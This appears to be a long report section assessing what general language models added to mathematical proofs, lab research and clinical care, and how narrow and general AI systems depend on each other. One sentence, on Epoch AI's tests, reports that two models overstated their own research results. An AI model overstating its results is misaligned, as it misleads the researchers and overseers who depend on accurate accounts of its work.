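Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein (2026) used three companies' models to write a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, but readers must still trust the Lean code for thirteen steps. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading user of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something people cannot understand should not count as a proof.

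That is a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain. AI proofs also aren't always unreadable. Human experts have worked through the October one, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and a shortened version of the full proof was ready for checking by 25 November.

A week before the Riemann hypothesis result was announced, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and as recently as July they expected one in the 2040s. Those forecasts already allowed for AI, so the wait without it could easily have been several decades. The best evidence for a shorter wait is a draft proof of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Masullo describes it as far from ready and acknowledges problems in it. If he can repair them, AI may have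 brought the result forward by only a year or two.

### Quantum theory and quantum computers

OpenAI's October proof covers half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use it constantly, but nobody had proved that the four-dimensional quantum theory makes mathematical sense. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof for the pure theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks. Five outside experts accepted it in November. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open late that month.

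The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading T items from its input. A polynomial of degree at most 2T gives its chance of answering yes. The conjecture states that any such polynomial that varies much must depend noticeably on at least one item. If so, an ordinary computer could read that item, simplify the polynomial and repeat until little uncertainty remains. On most inputs, it would not need exponentially more reads than the quantum computer.

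The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November with a non-public Anthropic model, as The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have understood the proof.

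### An attack on lattice problems

Quantum computers could one day break much of the encryption now in use, so governments are moving to systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The security of these systems depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding a very short route between two points of the grid. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers presenting results from an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, and the fourth describes a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure.

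The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, while a typical quasi-polynomial one might need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. Even 10³⁰ steps is an enormous number, and the attack also needs a large quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the main US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the move to the new systems.

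### How much did the newest models matter?

At least three of these results came from models the public could not use, and they are the clearest cases so far of new training producing new science. The Navier–Stokes result is the best documented. OpenAI took on the problem because its new model had done so much better on tests than earlier ones, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through.

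A public model might also have solved the problem. OpenAI does not report giving it to GPT-6 Astra with the same 10,000 agents. Public models were also improving fast. Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The translation took great skill, but the proof itself was one that people had found in the 1990s.

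### Disputes over credit

The Navier–Stokes proof followed an idea that others had already shown to be promising. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen how the outside force, an often-neglected part of the equations, might be used to make solutions blow up. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with the help of Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Tao wrote on his blog that mathematicians now widely expected the same of Navier–Stokes (*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, What's new).

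Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of this method, but Scientific American reports that the company denied this. OpenAI says that it started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, that neither its staff nor its agents saw the unpublished work, and that its proofs are very different. The company conceded in its announcement that data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the company also ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months.

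Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour led the company to spend millions of dollars on a problem it believed rivals had just solved, although Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only the Euler version. They published a stronger Navier–Stokes result ten weeks after OpenAI, when they could already read OpenAI's proof. OpenAI alone therefore probably brought the answer forward by months at most. General models as a class deserve much more credit, because both teams relied on them.

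The Yang–Mills dispute is about citation. The outside committee accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say that OpenAI did not properly credit the human work the proof rests on. A proof checker like Lean can't settle this because it tests only whether each step follows. In both cases, the models started from decades of published mathematics, without which they might have had to find many more steps themselves.

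### Could a specialised prover have done the same?

AlphaProof is the best reason to think so. It learned mostly from its own attempts, which Lean checked, and that method needs no knowledge of unrelated subjects such as history. Specialised systems have also moved beyond school problems. The company Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to translate the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions into Lean, and the translation is on Lean's list of milestones. OpenAI also used far more computing power on Navier–Stokes than most specialist companies could afford, so the comparison between general and specialised systems has hardly been fair.

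The reasons for doubt seem stronger. Translating a known proof is different from finding one, and public general models now translate proofs well. The Riemann proof combined ideas from distant parts of number theory, and most of those ideas exist only in papers written for people. OpenAI's agents read such papers, ran code and exchanged millions of messages. A system trained only on Lean could do little of this, and it would have had less human-written material to learn from than the Riemann proof contains.

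A specialised prover could probably have filled in many of the details once someone had laid out a strategy, but it is less clear that it could have found the strategy. None of the results in the table came from a narrow system, so there is little evidence yet that specialised provers would be enough during a pause.

### Consequences outside mathematics

Most of these theorems have changed nothing outside mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineers can keep using the Navier–Stokes equations, because real fluids are made of molecules and never reach infinite speed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns hundreds of conditional results into theorems, but people who needed those results in practice had usually assumed the hypothesis or found a way round it. For example, Alpöge's proof also covers a more general hypothesis, which guarantees that a fast 1970s test for prime numbers never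 fails. Encryption software has long used a randomised version of that test, whose chance of error is negligible.

The lattice results matter more because they concern standards that governments and companies are now adopting. NIST, the US standards agency, assessed the results within three days and said it remained confident in its standards.

The same skills are making software safer. Testing tries a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input of the kind it describes. Anthropic (2026) reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude wrote computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. People had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4,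 the core of a single operating system. The new proofs cover narrower properties, so the comparison overstates Claude's advantage, but few of these libraries would have such proofs if experts had to write them by hand.

Historians have benefited too. *‘Mixed feelings’* (AFP, 2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list in about a month. Ciphers, like proofs, suit repeated guessing and checking, because a wrong key usually produces gibberish and the right one produces readable text.

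## What have general language models added to laboratory research and medical care?

Biology and medicine have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Researchers have to grow cells to test an idea about them, and follow patients to learn whether medical advice helps. General language models have still become common in laboratories and clinics. They save researchers time, suggest hypotheses, and advise clinicians and patients. The evidence on time savings comes mainly from surveys, on hypotheses from a handful of cell experiments, and on care from a few large trials.

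### Seven hours a week

Scientists who save time with AI save nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, reports this figure from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that the average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, so the figure for all scientists must be lower. The seven-hour average also covers AI of every kind, and the scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so the saving cannot all be attributed to general models.

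Peter Hall of Scientific American reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output. He reports that 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

The survey also found that the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of the scientists and shrunk for about 25%. In addition, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These stages limit how much time AI can save by speeding up desk work. For example, if a project takes four months of reading, coding and writing and eight months of experiments, halving the desk work would shorten it from twelve months to ten, and even doing the desk work instantly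 would leave the eight months of experiments.

A longer list of ideas could help if scientists can pick the best ones. But in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, said that the team had not measured the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

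### How far to trust the estimates

These are scientists' own estimates, and people can be bad at judging how much time a tool saves. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A survey of their estimates would not have revealed the mistake, though AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

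The sample may also overrepresent frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels. BizPac Review (2026) describes a poll by the journal *Nature* in which only 25% of scientists used AI for research every day and 34% never did. More respondents thought AI was currently harming science (31%) than helping it (23%).

Usage logs are a more reliable record of what scientists do with AI, but they don't measure how much time it saves them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists often asked the model to propose a research direction, but when working out a specific question they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or assess it. Anthropic's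 *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the Anthropic study found that scientists use AI most where it already works well, and not on the problems they call hardest.

All three companies were studying the use of their own products. It is still quite believable that regular users save a few hours a week, but saved time does not necessarily lead to discoveries, which none of these figures measure.

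### Google's AI co-scientist

Several groups have built systems in which general models propose hypotheses for laboratories to test. The best known is Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents that run on Gemini. Switzerland Omics' *AI as a horizontal layer* (2026) and PsyPost describe the main steps:

1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language.
2. Some agents search the literature and write hypotheses, while others criticise them.
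3. The hypotheses compete in a tournament, in which agents compare them and rank them.
4. An "evolution" agent improves the leading ideas, for instance by combining two of them, and a "meta-review" agent collects the criticisms so that the next round can avoid the same faults.
5. Human experts choose which of the surviving ideas to test.

The loop resembles the one mathematicians use with Lean, except that another language model, not a proof checker, evaluates the output. A persuasive but false hypothesis can win the tournament, so the system's ranking is weak evidence until a laboratory has tested the hypothesis.

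Laboratories have tested the co-scientist's ideas in two areas of medicine. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it proposed repurposing existing drugs. Experts chose some of them, and these slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in dishes. The other test, on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, is more informative because it compared the co-scientist's choices with a scientist's. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the co-scientist for three drugs and picked two himself from those that featured prominently in the literature. His laboratory tried all five on live human liver cells. Some of the co-scientist's suggestions reduced scarring, but neither of Peltz's choices helped.

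With only five drugs, luck could easily explain the difference. The suggestions also may not have been new. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, the co-scientist picked good candidates out of a very large literature, which is useful but something a different expert might also have done.

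A third result attracted the most attention. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They concluded that the DNA uses tails from various viruses, which lets it enter various hosts. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist the same question, and it reached the same hypothesis in two days.

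Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the laboratory's ten years is misleading, because most of the ten years went on experiments, and the co-scientist did none. It also started with a well-posed question and the team's earlier papers. Penadés told New Scientist that everything needed had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. That is a real achievement, since other biologists had access to the same papers. But the laboratory had already confirmed the answer, so the co-scientist did not speed up this discovery. It might have saved years if the team had been able to use it in 2015 and had believed its answer enough to test it.

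### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also helps to interpret experiments. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed making cells at the back of the eye better at clearing away waste. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells. Robin analysed the results and proposed the next round of tests. It settled on ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Follow-up measurements of gene activity suggested that the drug works partly through the gene ABCA1, which helps cells get rid of fats.

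Doctors already knew ripasudil's effects on the eye, so Robin's contribution was to connect the drug with a different disease, though it could still fail in patients.

Journals took some time to publish this work. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that papers on both the co-scientist and Robin appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and says that the two systems' ideas hold up "at least in preliminary laboratory experiments". These are probably the year's strongest laboratory results from general models. General models deserve the credit for them, though a much simpler kind of system had already found a new use for an old drug, baricitinib.

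Kosmos, a later system from the same group of researchers, works mostly with data that scientists already have. Stanford HAI reports that it can work for up to 12 hours and that it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Collaborators said that one run did about six months' worth of research, though this is another self-report. Kosmos's developers asked independent scientists to check statements in its reports, and the scientists judged 79% of them accurate. Readers therefore need to verify a report's statements before relying on them.

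Laboratories have confirmed results from few other systems of this kind. Stanford HAI's examples include two possible cancer drug targets from OriGene and five new porous crystals from MOFGen. The Harvard computer scientist Marinka Zitnik writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. A system can learn from thousands of inexpensive, conclusive checks in mathematics, whereas each experiment in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

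### A disputed discovery

Anthropic's search for a system resembling CRISPR used newer models and far more of them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They noticed a repeating pattern around a known enzyme but did not find a new DNA sequence. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before. The company has set up a molecular biology laboratory where people run experiments on what the agents report.

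Critics objected that an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy to find, and that the discovery is working out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also said his team had already found this pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. The company denies that it did.

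If Mestre is right about who found the pattern first, the agents sped up its discovery very little, wherever they got the idea. The first objection matters more in the long run. CRISPR became valuable because scientists worked out in the laboratory how it cuts DNA. The pattern may turn out to matter, but for now it is a promising lead for further research.

### Replicating papers and doing open-ended research

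Another way to judge these models is to give them research tasks with a known standard of success. The scores that Stanford HAI collected were low:

| Test | Task | Best AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplicationBench | Reproduce whole astrophysics papers | Under 20% | Not given |
| PaperArena | Answer questions that need evidence from several papers | 38.8% | 83.5% (experts with PhDs) |
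| BixBench | Analyse real biological data | About 17% | Not given |
| AstaBench | Varied research tasks, from reading to full projects | About 53% | Not given |

These scores are out of date. The BixBench figure, for example, comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, and the best model on PaperArena was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. Stanford HAI's report also described major open problems in mathematics as "well beyond current capabilities" only months before general models began to solve them.

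More recent tests suggest that open-ended research remains difficult for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

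Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded against that standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are weaknesses of judgement more than of knowledge, and they would be a serious problem in a laboratory, where a poor choice of experiment can waste months.

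These recent tests all involve work on a computer. A system that does badly on them would probably do no better with living cells, but a high score doesn't rule out trouble with experiments that take weeks and give ambiguous results.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Medical care offers better evidence because researchers can count what happens to patients. The largest of these tests took place at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years, see most patients there without a doctor.

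The clinics used a tool called AI Consult, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinical officer types notes into a patient's record, the model reads them and offers advice without being asked. If the model classifies something in the notes as wrong or dangerous, the tool shows a red alert. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits the tool with making her take the sign seriously, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

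In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Randomising clinicians rather than patients made sense because a clinician who learned something from the tool's advice would still know it when treating the next patient. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

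| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

In the raw figures, patients did slightly better when their clinicians did not have the tool, but the two groups were unevenly spread between clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If the second clinic's patients were sicker, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, was that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more, so the tool may have helped a little, but the trial did not establish that it did.

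The clinicians' records did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinician had used the tool. The odds that they approved of the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. An earlier comparison of 39,849 visits in the same network found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But reviewers judge a visit largely by what the clinician wrote down, and a tool that comments on notes will tend to produce fuller notes even if the patient's treatment stays the same. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

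Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Getting clinicians to use the advice better might therefore have helped patients more than improving the model.

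The trial might also have missed a benefit for other reasons. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which left them with fewer cases to compare. Penda already audits its clinicians, so there was less to improve than there might be in a poorer rural clinic. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. The model cost about 4 cents a patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, but these figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

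### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Language models seem to help less when members of the public consult them alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and the rest could use whatever they normally would. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group.

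Much of the knowledge was lost in conversation because people left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A clinical officer in Nairobi knows what to write down, so the same kind of model gets more of the relevant details there. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* cites the study and advises patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a written case, which may differ from describing their own symptoms.

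### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than Kenya's clinics by letting AI act without a clinician's approval. Its first pilot began in December 2025 with a system from the start-up Doctronic that renews prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that about 190 common drugs qualify, but not painkillers, injections or drugs for attention deficit disorder. If the system approves a renewal, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy for a $4 fee. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* specifies that the system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

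Doctronic's system is based on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company's main evidence is a study in which the system agreed with clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care cases and with their treatment plans in 99%. The study did not measure patients' health, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that doctors review the system's decisions for the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, they check a sample of about 10%. These reviews would quickly expose frequent errors, but not rare, dangerous ones. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250.

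Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy expert at Stanford, raised concerns that the contract is unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient, and that a system's maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny once officials have accepted it.

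A second pilot started in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health can write new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The type of model Nolla uses is less clear. A narrow system trained on photographs of skin could do much of this work, so the pilot should not count as evidence about general models.

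Without either system, most patients would get the same prescription from a doctor a few days later. The possible benefit is that fewer people run out of medicine, or go without treatment because they cannot get an appointment. To measure this, researchers would have to compare these patients with similar ones who rely on doctors, and count missed doses and hospital visits as well as errors.

### How new did the models have to be?

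Most of the gains with any laboratory or clinical evidence came from models that are now old. OpenAI first released GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, in 2024. Google and FutureHouse announced the co-scientist and Robin in the first half of 2025, and Doctronic published its comparison with clinicians that July. The enzyme search used more recent models, but its value is still unknown. Time savings are harder to attribute to older or newer models, because scientists tend to switch to new models as they come out and the survey does not separate the hours that an older model would have saved.

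These models are old partly because it takes a long time to test anything on patients. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published about a year later. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o several times. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions. That seems likely, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that research agents also have plenty of room to improve. But a better model would not make liver cells grow faster, and clinicians in Nairobi often disregarded advice that was already good.

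## How far do narrow and general systems depend on each other?

So far, each advance has been classed as narrow or general by which kind of system did the hard step. That works for assigning credit, but a narrow system may still depend on general AI for its methods, chips or developers. If so, a pause on training the largest general models could also slow progress on narrow systems that the pause wouldn't cover.

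### What narrow systems took from general AI

The most important design that narrow scientific systems have borrowed from language research is probably the transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 to translate text, and it now underlies language models. It lets each item in a sequence draw on any other item, however far away. This helps a model interpret a pronoun that refers to an earlier sentence, or a DNA switch that can control a distant gene. AlphaFold 3 contains transformers, and according to *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, a review, they have become central to large models of gene activity in single cells.

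Diffusion methods became popular for generating images. Developers add random noise to real examples and train a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into something new. AlphaFold 3 uses this method to arrange atoms, MatterGen to propose crystals, and GenCast to generate possible weather. In using diffusion, these systems draw more on AI research in general than on chatbots.

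Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, also benefited from the AI industry's chips and people. IFP reports that Nvidia gave the researchers access to 2,000 of its H100 chips, and that the final training run would otherwise have cost about $10 million. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-wrote the Evo 2 paper. The researchers also borrowed techniques for studying the insides of language models. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, reports that these techniques revealed patterns inside Evo 2 that match the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out.

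General models now help build specialised ones. The Arc Institute uses AI agents to find and clean single-cell data for training other models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis*, turned language models' written descriptions into numbers and combined these with laboratory measurements. This let them group and label cells without training a new model.

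A pause would not undo any of this, but it might prevent some future borrowing. A limit on large training runs would still allow small models, where new methods often work first, but MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict some kinds of AI research.

### What general models take from narrow tools

A general model can run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. It writes a command containing the protein's sequence, and ordinary software runs AlphaFold and returns a file of atom positions and confidence scores. The general model reads the file and decides whether to change the sequence and try again.

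The general model and the narrow tool in such a system can each improve without the other. During a pause, a laboratory could connect an existing general model to a better structure predictor. A stronger general model connected to an old predictor would still receive that predictor's errors, such as those from AlphaFold 2's bias towards a protein's default shape.

### Four models in between

ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome are broad scientific models, while C2S-Scale began as a language model. Laboratories have confirmed some results from all four.

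ESM3 was trained on billions of proteins. Its developers represented each protein's sequence, structure and function as strings of symbols, hid some of them and trained the model to fill them in. A user can therefore specify the parts of a protein that matter and have the model supply the rest. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a test on green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to see other proteins inside cells. The team gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids from the core of the natural protein and tested 96 of the resulting designs. About a fifth of them glowed, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*. One was unlike any known protein but 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. ESM3 used that design as the starting point for another 96, including esmGFP, which is about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. Of esmGFP's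 229 amino acids, 96 differ from those of its closest known relative.

The developers equate that difference with 500 million years of evolution. The figure measures how far esmGFP is from known proteins, not how useful it is, and biologists already had good fluorescent proteins. Earlier ESM models may have been more useful in practice. Biohub says that researchers used them to improve antibodies, and that a version adapted by BioNTech and InstaDeep flagged all 16 Covid-19 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Biohub doesn't say how many harmless variants the model also flagged.

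Evo 2 has designed working viruses. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that researchers further trained the model on thousands of genomes similar to that of a small virus that infects bacteria. Of 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and stopped the target bacteria from growing, without affecting unrelated strains.

The team also used Evo 2 to control how tightly cells pack DNA, which affects which genes are active. Evo 2 wrote sequences, Enformer and Borzoi, two models more specialised than Evo 2, predicted how tightly they would be packed, and a search program kept the best. The team designed DNA whose loose and tight stretches spelled "EVO2" in Morse code, and the patterns measured in mouse stem cells closely matched the predictions. Designing DNA that behaves differently in different cells was harder, and only four of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference between two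 human cell lines.

**AlphaGenome**, from Google DeepMind, predicts thousands of laboratory measurements from a million letters of DNA, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell. Its main use is to estimate the effects of mutations outside the protein-coding parts of genes, where most human genetic variation lies. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) compared it with the best outside model on each of 26 tests of mutation effects, and it matched or beat that model on 25. Some of the outside models were built for a single task.

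Those tests used existing data. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of new predictions about the gene that determines whether blood is Rh-positive. The researchers edited human cells at a site where AlphaGenome predicted a large effect, and the gene became less active. Editing a site with a low score had much less effect. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers edited only two sites and the editing tool also changed some neighbouring DNA letters.

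C2S-Scale is a version of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable language models, retrained on cell data and biological text. Its developers wrote each cell's gene activity as a "sentence" that a language model can read. They sought a drug to make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal and identified silmitasertib, an existing drug (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025, *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*). In human cells of a type the model had not seen in training, silmitasertib alone had no effect, but with low-dose interferon it increased the display of the relevant immune markers by about 50%.

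Azizi and Perozzi say nobody had reported this effect before, though a result in cells is a long way from a treatment. It is also unclear how good C2S-Scale is in general. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports that it surpasses both specialised cell models and general language models. The independent comparison *scArchon* found that a Cell2Sentence model did not outperform other methods at predicting how cells respond to change, but it did not test the largest version, which needed more computer memory than was available.

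C2S-Scale counts as general under the sorting rule, but the language model it started from had only 27 billion weights and was far from the frontier. A pause on frontier training would not have stopped C2S-Scale, so not every advance that counts as general would be lost in a pause.

### Most borrowing in biology is from other biology models

Epoch AI's 2026 database lists 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Developers made 253 of them, about one in five, by further training an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The most common starting point was ESM-2, ESM3's predecessor (58 models), followed by ProtBERT (15), AlphaFold 2 (7) and ProtGPT2 (7). All four are protein models, so developers could mostly continue this kind of work if training of general models halted.

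Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and few of the models have published compute figures, but it fits the models' heavy reliance on a few public collections. Of the 1,009 models with known training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, more than any other source. These counts are uncertain because language models extracted most of the entries and people fully reviewed only 72.

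ESM3 and C2S-Scale are partial counterexamples. Their developers report that larger versions could do things smaller ones could not. They had an interest in promoting large models, but the claim is plausible where data are plentiful, as they are for protein sequences. Measured protein structures were much scarcer, so ESM3's developers added hundreds of millions of predicted structures to its training data.

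### Will general models replace specialised ones?

The argument that general systems will replace narrow ones relies on Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods tend to work best as computing power grows. Something like this has happened within biology. AlphaGenome beats many single-task models, and AlphaFold 3 has less knowledge of proteins built into its design than AlphaFold 2. But both learned from biological data, so their success does not show that a model trained mainly on text could replace them.

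IFP replies that scientists would need new datasets either way. This matters because some of the missing data will be hard to get. Seismologists have few recordings of large earthquakes, and biologists are still developing ways to follow many molecules inside a cell over time. A larger language model would not supply those measurements, though it might help people decide which ones to make.

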